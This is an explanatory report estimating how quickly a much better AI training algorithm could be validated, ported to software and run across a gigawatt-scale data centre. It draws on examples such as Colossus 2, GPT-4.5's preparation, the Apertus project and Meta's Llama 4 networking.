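# How quickly a new AI training algorithm could be scaled across a large data centre

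## What a hardware overhang is and which delay is in question

A hardware overhang exists when the computing hardware for much more capable AI is already available and only the algorithm is missing. Companies now operate data centres with hundreds of thousands of AI chips and keep building larger ones. If researchers found a much better way to train AI systems, they could use it at large scale without first building new data centres. They would still have to check that the discovery holds up in larger tests, engineers would have to rewrite software, and the training itself would take time. Forecasters' estimates of the whole delay range from hours to years.

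### Weights, training runs and chips

A modern AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called its weights. A training run is the continuous job that produces them. It usually starts with random values and changes them a little at each step in the direction that would have improved the model's output on the latest batch of data. The training algorithm is the recipe for the run, including the model's structure and the rule for changing the weights. Once the run ends, the weights are a file, and whoever has it can copy it to other machines. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers or actions.

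In a large training run, all the chips work on one set of weights and keep exchanging results, so a single failed chip can stall the rest. Inference, by contrast, splits into many separate jobs, each needing only a small group of chips.

Both run on accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Engineers count the arithmetic in FLOP, or operations on decimal numbers, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Because chips differ so much, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, converts them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines this unit as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used GPU. The totals in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of a large site in Memphis, imply a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second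 for each H100-equivalent, in a coarse 8-bit number format.

No training job reaches that peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a job achieves in useful arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, for example, the same chip would deliver 8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

### Two meanings of the term

The idea goes back at least to October 2010. At a conference in Munich that month, Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined an argument then common among AI researchers. It held that hardware would cheaply exceed the power of the human brain within a few decades, that the software would follow within two more, and that human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060. The weak point is the claim about software. In *Why early singularities are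 softer* (2010), a summary posted the day after the talk, Sandberg noted that hardware had grown a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable rise in machine intelligence. This suggested to him that rare insights and slow experiments limit the rate of progress, and that ten times as many researchers would not make it ten times faster.

The outcome depends on whether hardware or insight is scarce. If hardware is scarce, the first human-level AI will use roughly all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little for further copies. The supply of chips will then limit further progress. If insight is scarce, hardware will keep growing beyond what human-level AI needs. When the insight comes, whoever has it can immediately run many copies of the AI, or faster and larger versions. Sandberg concluded that if human-level AI arrived late, it would probably also arrive suddenly.

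Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon took up the idea in 2012. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called it a "computing overhang" and described AIs copying themselves across cheap hardware until they outnumbered people. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, lists it as one reason AI might pass quickly from human level to far beyond. The discussion in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group's post on the book's chapter about this transition, includes a good objection that if hardware is cheap and helps, developers will have bought plenty of it well before they reach human-level AI, leaving no reserve. One participant answered that the right algorithm might be so unlike its predecessors that it does not work at all until it suddenly does, but conceded that this does not explain the sudden jump.

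The objection has proved partly right, since developers did buy the hardware and are using it. But the objection only rules out idle chips. If a better algorithm appeared, owners could switch over the chips that are busy with today's models.

*Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference article by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defined the term in its older sense, as a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time the software for them exists. That meaning concerns inference, while a newer one concerns training compute that developers could use but do not. *Taboo compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that researchers use the phrase in several incompatible ways. Its best candidate for a standard definition is that an overhang exists to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. AI Impacts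 later commented that the inference meaning had become less common.

The post also points out that the statement "enough hardware exists" is uninformative without an assumption about the algorithm, because with good enough methods developers could train human-level AI on very little hardware. The delay in question here is therefore the time it would take to get a new algorithm running on all the installed chips, assuming it makes far better use of them. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes a case close to this one, since it defines the overhang by new algorithms that use existing computing power much more efficiently.

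Training a model takes far more chips than running one copy of it, so when a large training run ends, the same chips can run many copies. AI Impacts concluded that one training run could create a capability nobody had before and let anyone with the weights use it in bulk.

Some people worried about AI have used the same observation to argue for advancing it as fast as possible, so that the best systems would always occupy a large share of the world's chips and no single breakthrough could lead to thousands of copies running at once. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of a book that warns against building superhuman AI, says that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman used this argument in 2023 and then undercut it by rushing to build much more hardware. The page replies that a system which needs a huge share of the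 world's computing power might still discover algorithms that need far less, and that the end of training would free hardware anyway. The reply seems right as far as it goes, because using all the chips today gives no protection against an algorithm that gets more out of each one.

### A gigawatt and a million accelerators

The size of a data centre is usually given in megawatts, which can be converted to a number of chips using figures from an existing site. Colossus 2, in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI's profile of the site draws on a stock-market filing that lists about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, 110,000 of the newer GB300s, and at least 220,000 more GB300s from a later expansion, for a total of about 440,000 accelerators. Epoch puts the site's IT power, the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone, at 946 MW, or about 2.15 kW per accelerator,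 including its share of servers and networking.

Cooling comes on top. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for operators such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others to get a site's total demand at peak. With those factors the arithmetic is as follows:

| Accelerators of the Colossus 2 type | IT power | Total with cooling |
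|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 kW | 2.6–3.0 kW |
| 440,000 | 946 MW | 1.1–1.3 GW |
| 1,000,000 | 2.15 GW | 2.6–3.0 GW |

A gigawatt of IT power can run about 465,000 such chips, or 330,000 to 390,000 if it also has to cover cooling. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 0.8 GW on average. A site could run more chips on the same power if they were weaker and each drew less.

Colossus 2 was the largest site on Epoch's list in September 2026, but in the November edition Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle leads with about 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2, still at 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene at about 824 MW. Colossus 2 was still ahead in computing capacity at the start of November, with about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, as the Russian site iXBT reported from Epoch's data in *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026). Because one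 newer chip can count as more than one H100, a headline about "a million H100s" can describe fewer than half a million physical chips. Both numbers matter for the delay, because computing capacity determines how much arithmetic a site can do in a day and the number of physical chips determines how many parts must start together and how many can fail.

All these figures are estimates. Epoch says its IT power figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Owners' announcements deserve more caution. In January 2026 The News International's *Elon Musk’s xAI launches world’s first Gigawatt AI supercluster* reported that Colossus 2 had crossed 1 GW, when Epoch's estimate was 239 MW. On 29 November Musk announced a grid connection that would add almost another gigawatt. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) noted that the utility had not confirmed a figure or a date,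 and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW.

No single site therefore has a million accelerators of the current Nvidia type yet. The largest project that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, enough to power roughly 1.05 million chips like those in Memphis. The wait may not be long by industry standards, since Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

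Installed capacity is also an upper limit on what one training run could use. Colossus 2 serves three companies (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding firm Cursor), and Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre whether or not a network connects them. Published measurements of single training jobs reach about 100,000 accelerators, so any time given for a job on a million is an extrapolation.

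### The delay as a sum of five stages

The delay begins when researchers have a first convincing result at small scale, meaning that the new algorithm clearly beats the old one in an experiment that uses a tiny part of the hardware. It ends when a system trained with that algorithm at full scale is running on a large part of the site. The delay has five stages.

| Stage | What happens | It ends with |
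|---|---|---|
| Validation | Researchers test the algorithm at increasing scale | Enough evidence to risk a full run |
| Porting | Engineers rewrite it to run fast and correctly on the installed chips and network | Software ready for the full site |
| Launch | Operators free the accelerators and start one job on all of them | The first normal training step |
| Training | The job produces the weights | Finished weights |
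| Rollout | Operators distribute the weights and put them to use | The new system at work |

This leaves out the years of research before the discovery and the time spent on construction. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and an overhang removes that wait.

If the stages ran strictly one after another, the delay would be their plain sum:

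T = T(validation) + T(porting) + T(launch) + T(training) + T(rollout)

A developer in a hurry would overlap some of the stages, so the sum of their times is an upper bound on the total delay. Validation and porting are the easiest to overlap, because engineers can start writing fast code as soon as the early tests look good. To use invented numbers, if validation takes six weeks, porting takes four, and porting begins at the start of week three, the two together take six weeks instead of ten. Operators can also check the network and clear old jobs off part of the site before the software is ready, and prepare the inference software while training runs.

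Other steps have a fixed order. Training cannot begin before the job has started, and nobody can distribute the final weights until training has finished. But a developer can skip the later tests and go straight to a full run, which saves the remaining validation time if the algorithm works at scale and wastes the whole site's time if it does not. The temptation to do this depends on how long the tests take, how often promising algorithms fail at larger scale, and how close competitors are.

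When the delay ends depends partly on the reason for measuring it. For economic effects, it ends when the system is in wide use. For dangerous capabilities, it can end earlier, when training finishes or even before, because a developer can save a copy of the weights mid-run and test it internally.

### How much warning the delay would give

Sandberg argued in 2010 that the length of the delay matters. If a breakthrough takes effect almost at once, most societies will be unprepared, its owners will have little time to make the systems safe, and the advantage of being first will tempt them to cut corners. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an analysis of AI systems that improve their own software, adds that most proposals for regulating AI rely on hardware, for example by tracking stocks of chips or by requiring safety tests for models trained above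 a certain amount of compute. In an overhang, these measures give governments much less warning, because the chips and buildings are already in place and nothing visible from outside has to change when the algorithm does. A compute threshold would not flag the new model until its training run was under way, and might never flag it if the algorithm reached the same abilities with less compute. The developer would know of the discovery from the first day, and governments would mostly depend on what it told them and when. If the remaining stages take months, officials have time to ask for tests and act on the results. With a delay of a few days, they would need rules and safeguards that were in force before the discovery.

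## Testing whether a new algorithm works at larger scale

The first convincing result for a new algorithm will probably come from a very small run. If every chip at Colossus 2 worked on one job at 40% utilisation, the site would do about 9 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second, or 7 × 10²⁷ in 90 days. Both figures are extrapolations. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP on any one model when they compared seven years of training recipes. Colossus 2 could do that much computation in about a hundredth of a second. A leading company would start from larger experiments, but going straight from an experiment of that size to a 90-day run would mean using almost 700 million times as much compute.

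A new algorithm's advantage can shrink, vanish or grow at larger scale. Training can also break down for reasons that never arise in a small model.

### How an advantage changes with scale

Researchers usually compare language models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better, but loss can't reach zero because no model can predict text perfectly. Compute-equivalent gain measures a new algorithm's advantage over an old one. If the old algorithm needs ten times as much training compute to reach the same loss, the gain is 10×.

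Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how this gain changes with scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The models were tiny by current standards, with 1.6 million to 29 million weights in the transformers and 1.6 million to 20.5 million in the LSTMs. The team tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) for each design, then compared the compute needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the loss floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. Extending the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a gain of about 77×. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, the switch from the LSTM to an early form of transformer accounts for a 352× gain on its own.

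The advantage of most other improvements grew little with scale. When the team undid four changes made to the transformer since 2017, the older version improved with compute at nearly the same rate as the modern one. Most single changes gave a gain of less than 2×.

The 352× estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and the gain might not keep growing at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the gain rose from 7.9× to 29× within the range they tested, which is enough to show that one small experiment can badly understate an algorithm's benefit.

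An algorithm could even look worse at first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the old algorithm's excess loss (the part above the floor) by 19% and the new one's by 25%, but that the new one's excess loss starts 10% higher. After one tenfold increase it is still 2% higher, so a lab that stopped there would reject the new algorithm. After two increases it is 6% lower, and after three it is 13% lower, at which point the old algorithm would need about 4.4 times the compute to match it.

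Gains also shrink when researchers combine them. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, all the improvements together were worth 7.9×, while multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7×. Patel and Han's results show a similar gap. They trained combinations of model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and measured a gain of 3.7× from the recipes and 12.0× from the data. Those gains would multiply to 44×, but their joint estimate of 1.57× a year comes to only about 15× over six years. An algorithm that beats a plain baseline threefold may therefore add much less to a company's current recipe, which already contains many other improvements, so a useful test has to start from that recipe.

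One of Patel and Han's recipes, NeoX, did better than the 2019 recipe at every size up to 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP but fell behind at 10¹⁹ FLOP. They suspect noise in their benchmark, because NeoX still had the lower loss on text kept out of training. Researchers have to repeat runs with different random starting values to tell a real reversal from chance, which takes a lot of compute when the runs are large.

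### Faults that small runs do not show

In training, the correction signals (gradients) pass back through every layer of the model. They can grow out of control or fade to nothing, and both are more likely with more layers and longer runs. Patel and Han argue that much of the value of model research since 2019 came from removing such obstacles, which made larger amounts of compute usable. Small runs show little of this value, because a technique that prevents a breakdown at 100 billion weights may have no visible benefit at 100 million, where the breakdown never occurs.

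Arithmetic errors can also depend on scale. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, relays an unnamed person's account of a bug that slowed the original training of GPT-4. The system was adding up numbers from many chips in a 16-bit format, in which the gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers get larger. If a program adds 1 to a total ten thousand times in this format, the total stops growing at 2,048 (the post says 1,024), because each further addition is smaller than the gap to the next number and gets rounded away. The result is about a fifth of the correct sum. With only a thousand additions the result is exactly right, so a test on a thousand chips could miss the bug.

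The same post describes a fault that the training loss can hide. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each word to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. To keep the load even during training, engineers can let each expert select which words it processes. Whether an expert takes an early word then depends partly on later words, so the model trains with information it won't have when it is used. The post repeats a rumour that this explains the disappointing quality of Meta's Llama 4. Like the GPT-4 story, that is hearsay, but the mechanism is sound, so a good training loss isn't sufficient evidence that an algorithm works.

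The person quoted there expects new faults at every new scale and doubts that engineers can work through a fixed list of them. If that's right, tests below full size can make a failure less likely but can't rule it out.

### Predicting each run from the ones before it

Developers can jump from small to large in stages because loss tends to follow a simple curve, called a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

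L is the loss, C the training compute and E the floor. Researchers fit the constants A and α to their runs, and α sets how fast the excess loss, L − E, falls as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues used a floor of 1.9 and found an α of 0.093 for their transformers. At that α, ten times the compute multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81.

A series of tests would go roughly like this:

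1. Train the old and the new algorithm at several small sizes, with several learning rates and random starts at each, and fit a curve to both.
2. Use the curves to predict the loss of a run ten times larger, with a margin of error, and write the prediction down before the run starts.
3. Do the run and compare, watching the size of the gradients and the training speed as well as the loss.
4. If the result falls within the margin and the new algorithm keeps its lead, add the result to the fit and move up to the next size. Otherwise stop and find out whether the cause is a bug, a badly chosen setting or an advantage that fades.

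Missing the predicted loss by a small amount can mean wasting much of a run's compute. Suppose a test run ends at a loss of 2.90, which is 1.00 above the floor, and the scaling law predicts 2.71 for a run with ten times the compute. A result of 2.72 would be fine. A result of 2.80 would match the law's prediction for a run with only about three times the test run's compute, so the developer would have wasted more than two thirds of the larger run.

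Even a well-fitted scaling law can be wrong outside the range of its data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that favoured using extra compute for larger models more than for extra data. Two years later, DeepMind researchers working on the Chinchilla model found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues recount that later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models and partly to a weight count that left some weights out. By Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, the two rules are about equally efficient in the range Kaplan tested, so more tests at those sizes would not have exposed the problem. At the scale of 2023 training runs, the older rule needs 3.7 times as much compute as the newer one.

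### Carrying settings over from small models

Before a training run, researchers have to choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate, the amount of data per step and the size of the random starting weights. The best values change with the size of the model. Researchers can try dozens of combinations on a small model but not at full scale, where each attempt would occupy the data centre for weeks.

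Maximal update parametrisation, or muP, is a set of rules that keeps the best settings nearly constant as a model gets wider. Each output of a layer is a sum over all the layer's inputs. Adam, a widely used method for updating weights, changes each weight by roughly the same small amount per step, which depends on the learning rate. In a wider layer, more of these changes add up in the same direction, so a learning rate that suits a narrow model makes a wide one overshoot. MuP divides the learning rate of the inner layers by the increase in width and adjusts the starting weights and the output layer to match. If 0.01 works best at a width of 256, the inner layers of a model 32 times wider, at 8,192, get a learning rate of about 0.0003 without a new search.

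CompleteP extends the idea to depth. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total, so a deeper model adds more results. CompleteP scales down every layer's contribution in proportion to the number of layers, so that a training step changes the total by about the same amount at any depth.

These rules don't fully determine the best learning rate, which also depends on how long the run lasts and how much data goes into each step. Developers still need measurements to account for both. Patel and Han searched for the best learning rate at five combinations of model size and data, fitted a formula and used it for most of their other runs. Some recipes come with such a formula. Patel and Han did not have to fit their own for OLMo-2, the 2025 recipe in their study, because it has published settings for small models.

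A new algorithm has no such formula yet. The muP rules follow from how particular layers and update methods behave, so an algorithm that changes either may need a new derivation, or at least new measurements. It is hard to say how long this would take. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with a simpler update method than Adam when each step used more than 128 examples. They add that the field took many years to find the best way to scale transformers, and that another architecture might need similar effort. An organisation with a huge site and a strong motive would surely be faster, but this evidence is the best reason to think that validating a radically new algorithm could take months.

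### What a series of tests costs

If the final run would occupy the whole site for 90 days, a developer could first test the algorithm with one run at each of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the final compute. On the whole site, these runs would take 13 minutes, 2.2 hours, 22 hours and 9 days. Together they would take only 10 days of machine time and use 11% as much compute as the final run.

One run per size is not enough, though, because the developer has to compare settings, repeat runs and train the old algorithm alongside the new one. A more realistic plan puts many runs at the bottom and few at the top:

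| Size of each run | Number of runs | Share of final compute | Time on the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 1% | 0.9 days |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2% | 1.8 days |
| 1% | 4 | 4% | 3.6 days |
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 9 days |
| Total | 125 | 17% | 15.3 days |

The numbers of runs are invented, and the times assume that chips work as efficiently in the tests as in the final run. A small model can't keep hundreds of thousands of chips busy, so the operators would divide the chips among many runs. A hundred small runs at once, each on a hundredth of the chips, would also take 0.9 days.

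The developer can train runs of the same size in parallel, but needs the results from each size to set the learning rate and predict the loss for the next. People also need time to study the results and fix problems. If this takes two days after each size, the series takes about 23 days. If the 10% run exposes a serious fault and the developer repeats the run, the total rises to 34 days.

If the final run were shortened to 30 days, the tests would need only 5 days of machine time, but the analysis would still take 8 days. Porting also limits how soon the tests can be done, because although the smallest ones can run on slow, provisional code, a 10% run on the whole site needs software that is almost ready for the final run.

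### How OpenAI prepared GPT-4.5

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* announced the company's largest model to date on 27 February 2025. Members of the team later described how they had prepared it in a recorded discussion, "Pre-Training GPT-4.5". According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary with quotations, the project began about two years before the discussion, when OpenAI knew that a large new cluster was coming. Work started roughly a year before the training run, and for the last six to nine months of that year, researchers and systems engineers designed the model together.

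Much of the preparation was testing. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, a set of annotated excerpts, quotes the team as having done several "very large de-risking runs". They added new features in a careful order and checked that each one still helped as the runs grew. Even so, parts of the system scaled in ways they had not expected.

The team also started the final run with known problems, because fixing them all first would have delayed it unreasonably. Early on, they expected the run to take something like two years, but the estimate fell as they fixed faults along the way. One crash occurred only once in a hundred or a thousand steps, so a short test could easily have missed it. When the team voted on the likely cause of a group of bugs, the correct explanation got the fewest votes. The cause was a simple summation function in PyTorch, the widely used software library their code relied on, which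 failed only in a rare case that their run happened to trigger. Fixing it removed several problems that had looked unrelated.

According to Deciphr AI, GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. Repeating an old success is much easier, and a member of the team guessed that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch.

The year of preparation is too long as an estimate for a hardware overhang, because OpenAI spent part of it waiting for hardware, and the team was combining many changes and rebuilding its systems at the same time. But GPT-4.5 was still a GPT, so the team knew the basic design well and could use the scaling laws of earlier models. A team scaling an unfamiliar algorithm would lack that experience, and the gap between hundreds of people and five to ten suggests that the experience matters a lot.

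GPT-4.5 also shows that a successful training run can still produce a disappointing model. The tests predict loss, and the team reported that a lower loss brought more common sense and a better grasp of nuance. But Lockwood argues that the improvement didn't justify the price, which was 15 times that of GPT-4o for input text and 10 times for output. So a developer deciding whether to devote a whole site to a new algorithm has to test what the models can do as well as how well they predict text.

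### Skipping tests

A developer with a competitor close behind might skip the 10% run and start the final run immediately. In the example above, this saves 11 days, including the analysis. The final run also serves as a test, because engineers can see its loss from the first hours and repair faults as they go. OpenAI's experience suggests they will have to make such repairs anyway. If the algorithm's advantage grows with scale, a large run may be the only way to see how good it is.

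Whether skipping an 11-day test saves time on average depends on how likely a serious fault is and how soon the developer would notice it. If the fault ruins all 90 days of training, skipping the test saves time only if the chance of such a fault is below about 12% (11 divided by 90). If the developer notices after 20 days, the threshold rises to 55%. Both figures assume that the test would have caught the fault, and they exclude the time for repairs. Gross failures usually show up early, but the dangerous faults are slow to appear, such as a small error in the arithmetic or a model that reaches a good loss and then does badly in use. Noticing them also takes judgement. In the excerpts from Lockwood, a member of the GPT-4.5 team says that about half the signs that looked very bad turned out to be harmless.

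Running the large test alongside the final run doesn't help much. A test with 10% of the final run's compute, on a tenth of the chips, takes the full 90 days, so its results come too late to act on. A test with 1% of the compute takes 9 days on the same chips, so it is a quick precaution for a developer who risks starting the final run without waiting for a large test.

A failed run wastes up to three months of the site's output and may lose the developer its lead. The developer would still have a product, because its old models still work and can still improve. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all the gains came from later stages of training. OpenAI had "pretraining problems" in that period, which it has since fixed. A developer with such a fallback can risk using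 a new algorithm, and a small lead over its rivals would give it a reason to.

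## Adapting software and chips to the new algorithm

Code that is poorly adapted to the installed chips can make the full training run many times longer. Training time is the total arithmetic divided by the chips' useful speed, so a run that takes 90 days at 40% utilisation takes 900 days at 4%. This tenfold slowdown would also cancel a tenfold compute-equivalent gain, because the site would do a tenth of the arithmetic at a tenth of the speed.

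A developer could start the run on slow code and swap in better code later, since a run can resume from a saved copy of its state. If a run takes 90 days at 40% of the chips' peak speed, and engineers need 60 days to reach that speed, waiting for them gives a total of 150 days. Starting immediately at 4% gives 144 days, because the first 60 days complete only six days' worth of training at 40%. If the first version already reaches 30%, the total falls to 105 days. Most of the benefit comes from reaching a tolerable speed, and engineers can make the last improvements during the run.

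### What engineers have to rewrite

A kernel is a small program, tuned to one type of chip, that carries out one operation of a model, such as multiplying two matrices. Its speed often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers but can load only about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second from its main memory, so it has to do about 300 operations per byte to reach full speed. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes almost 1,400 operations per byte. A formula that applies ten operations to each number separately takes only 2.5 per byte, so the chip runs at less than 1% of its peak speed. Good kernels therefore merge several such steps, so that intermediate results stay in the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units. If nobody has written a good kernel for one of an algorithm's operations, that operation can hold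 up all the others.

Engineers also have to divide the job among the chips. In training with Adam, each weight typically takes up about 16 bytes, including its gradient and Adam's running averages. A model with 70 billion weights then needs about 1.1 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes, so at least 14 chips have to share one copy. There are four common ways to divide the work:

| Method | What each accelerator or group handles | What the accelerators exchange |
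|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and its own part of each batch | Gradients, once per training step |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of the matrices in every layer | Partial results, inside every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | The output of one group of layers, which the next group needs |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in a mixture of experts | The words that the router sends to each expert |

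Large runs combine these methods. For example, a job on 4,096 accelerators could use 4-way tensor parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 128 copies of the model (4 × 8 × 128 = 4,096). Where each part goes depends on how often it has to exchange data. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network that Meta built to train its Llama 4 models. A message to another rack in the same zone takes 7 times as long to arrive as one within a rack, a message to another zone takes 15 times as long, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long. Tensor parallelism therefore belongs on the shortest links, while data parallelism can tolerate long ones. A new algorithm that needed frequent exchanges across the whole site would not fit this arrangement.

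Many of these exchanges are collective communication, in which every accelerator in a group takes part, for instance to add up gradients. Standard libraries provide the usual patterns, but an algorithm with a different pattern needs new code, which has to run alongside the arithmetic without slowing it down.

Engineers must still choose a number format. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, and an H100's peak speed in 8-bit format is twice its 16-bit peak. But one common 8-bit format has only eight values from 16 up to (but not including) 32, so engineers keep quantities sensitive to rounding, such as long sums, in longer formats. They know from experience which parts of a transformer tolerate rounding, but they would have to find this out for a new algorithm. They could begin in 16-bit format, at half the 8-bit peak speed.

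### Familiar and unfamiliar algorithms

A variant of the transformer leaves most of this software intact. The team behind the Swiss language model Apertus, for example, could keep using Megatron-LM, Nvidia's existing framework for training transformers, with a modest number of changes. One change to the model was to replace the activation function, a simple formula that transforms each number between two matrix multiplications, with xIELU. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that even this small change stopped the job from running, because the Python code for xIELU did not work with PyTorch's compiler in certain software versions. Engineers at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre wrote a kernel that fixed the problem, then made the kernel about 20% faster.

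Capsule networks, a design for computer vision, needed much more work. They include an operation called routing by agreement, in which agreement between parts of the network determines where each output goes. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) cites a 2019 study in which researchers tried to train capsule networks on modern accelerators. The operations ran reasonably well on CPUs, but performance collapsed on GPUs and TPUs. Better kernels might have recovered some of the lost performance, but someone would have had to write them for a still unproven design.

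Recurrent networks such as the LSTM have a different problem, because they need the result for one word before they can start on the next. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which produces large matrix multiplications. Engineers can still train an LSTM on many texts in parallel, but no kernel can remove the dependency between words within each text.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, guesses in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) that leading companies put about five engineer-years into optimising inference for each model architecture. If the work divided perfectly among 50 engineers, it would take about five weeks. It wouldn't divide perfectly, but much of it is polishing that a developer could postpone. Training adds further work, because it needs kernels for the backward pass, which computes the gradients, and code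 for a far larger network of chips.

### Getting Apertus to run on 4,096 GPUs

The Apertus project shows how much can go wrong even with a fairly ordinary transformer on finished hardware. Its largest model has 70 billion weights and was trained on up to 4,096 GPUs of the Swiss supercomputer Alps. Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a GPU with a CPU. It was built for many kinds of science and had never been used for a complete training project of this size.

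Early runs were unstable, and their speed varied widely. Coles and colleagues traced the trouble to many separate causes, including these:

| Problem | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow exchanges on many machines | Urgent control messages waited in the same queue as ordinary traffic | A correction to the network library |
| Crashes in long jobs | A Linux bug with a published fix from 2022, still present in the version approved for Alps | A workaround inside Nvidia's driver |
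| GPUs short of memory | Linux kept copies of files in GPU memory and failed to clear them | Clearing the copies and checking free memory before each job |
| Crashes at the start of a job | A defect in Nvidia's compiler, almost certain to strike in large jobs | A newer version of the compiler |
| Uneven training speed | Other users' jobs competed for the same storage | Moving the training data to faster storage |
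| Unstable gradients late in training | Megatron-LM delayed part of the gradient calculation | Removing the delay |

Communication became the main bottleneck once the job ran correctly. The software exchanged gradients in many small messages, each with a fixed delay, so the team bundled them into fewer, larger ones. They also regrouped the layers in the pipeline, which kept more GPUs busy but increased the traffic between them.

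After these changes, the 70-billion-weight model processed about 723 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second on each GPU. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so each GPU did 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or about 31% of its 16-bit peak. When the team went from 32 to 4,096 GPUs without changing the amount of data per step, each GPU kept about 80% of its earlier speed, so 128 times as many GPUs did the work about 102 times as fast.

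The core of the project took roughly eight months, including about five for training the two models. Preparation had begun in 2024. This timeline is too pessimistic for an overhang, because most of the faults came from the machine and its system software. A company that already trains large models on its site will have found most of these faults, and a new algorithm would benefit from the repairs. Coles and colleagues conclude that stability and performance depended more on how the system's parts interacted than on the model's architecture.

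However, old faults can return when the load changes. After finishing its 70-billion-weight model, the Apertus team trained one with 8 billion weights on fewer machines. The smaller model got through the training data faster and put more strain on the storage system, and problems that had seemed solved came back. The architecture and the computer were the same for both models, whereas a new algorithm could change the demands on memory, network and storage at once.

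### The communication code for Llama 4

At around 100,000 GPUs, even the standard libraries need modifying. Meta started with NCCL, Nvidia's library for collective communication. NCCL copies outgoing data into a buffer, sends it in pieces and copies it out of another buffer at the other end. The GPU's arithmetic units do the copying, which slows down any matrix multiplication running at the same time. The pieces, of 128 to 512 kilobytes, were also too small for Meta's longest links. As a hypothetical example, suppose a sender has to wait 100 microseconds for permission to send each piece. A link that carries 50 gigabytes a second could move 5 megabytes during that wait, so sending one 512-kilobyte piece at a time would leave the link idle for about 90% of the time.

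Si and colleagues built a replacement called NCCLX, in which an ordinary processor directs transfers straight from one GPU's memory to another's. This freed the arithmetic units, but whole messages now entered the network at once and filled the switches. The engineers went back to splitting messages into segments and limited how many could be in transit at a time, with higher limits for more distant GPUs.

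Each form of parallelism needed its own changes:

- For pipeline parallelism, direct transfers were 1.09 to 2.7 times as fast as NCCL's copying method for medium-sized messages.
- For tensor parallelism, the new code starts multiplying as soon as the first part of the data arrives. In a test on a single machine, the standard approach took 1.57 times as long.
- For data parallelism, NCCL at first offered only a ring, in which data passes from neighbour to neighbour. With 1,024 participants, a ring needs 1,023 steps to give everyone all the data. Meta added older methods from scientific computing, one of which doubles the amount each participant holds at every step and needs only ten.
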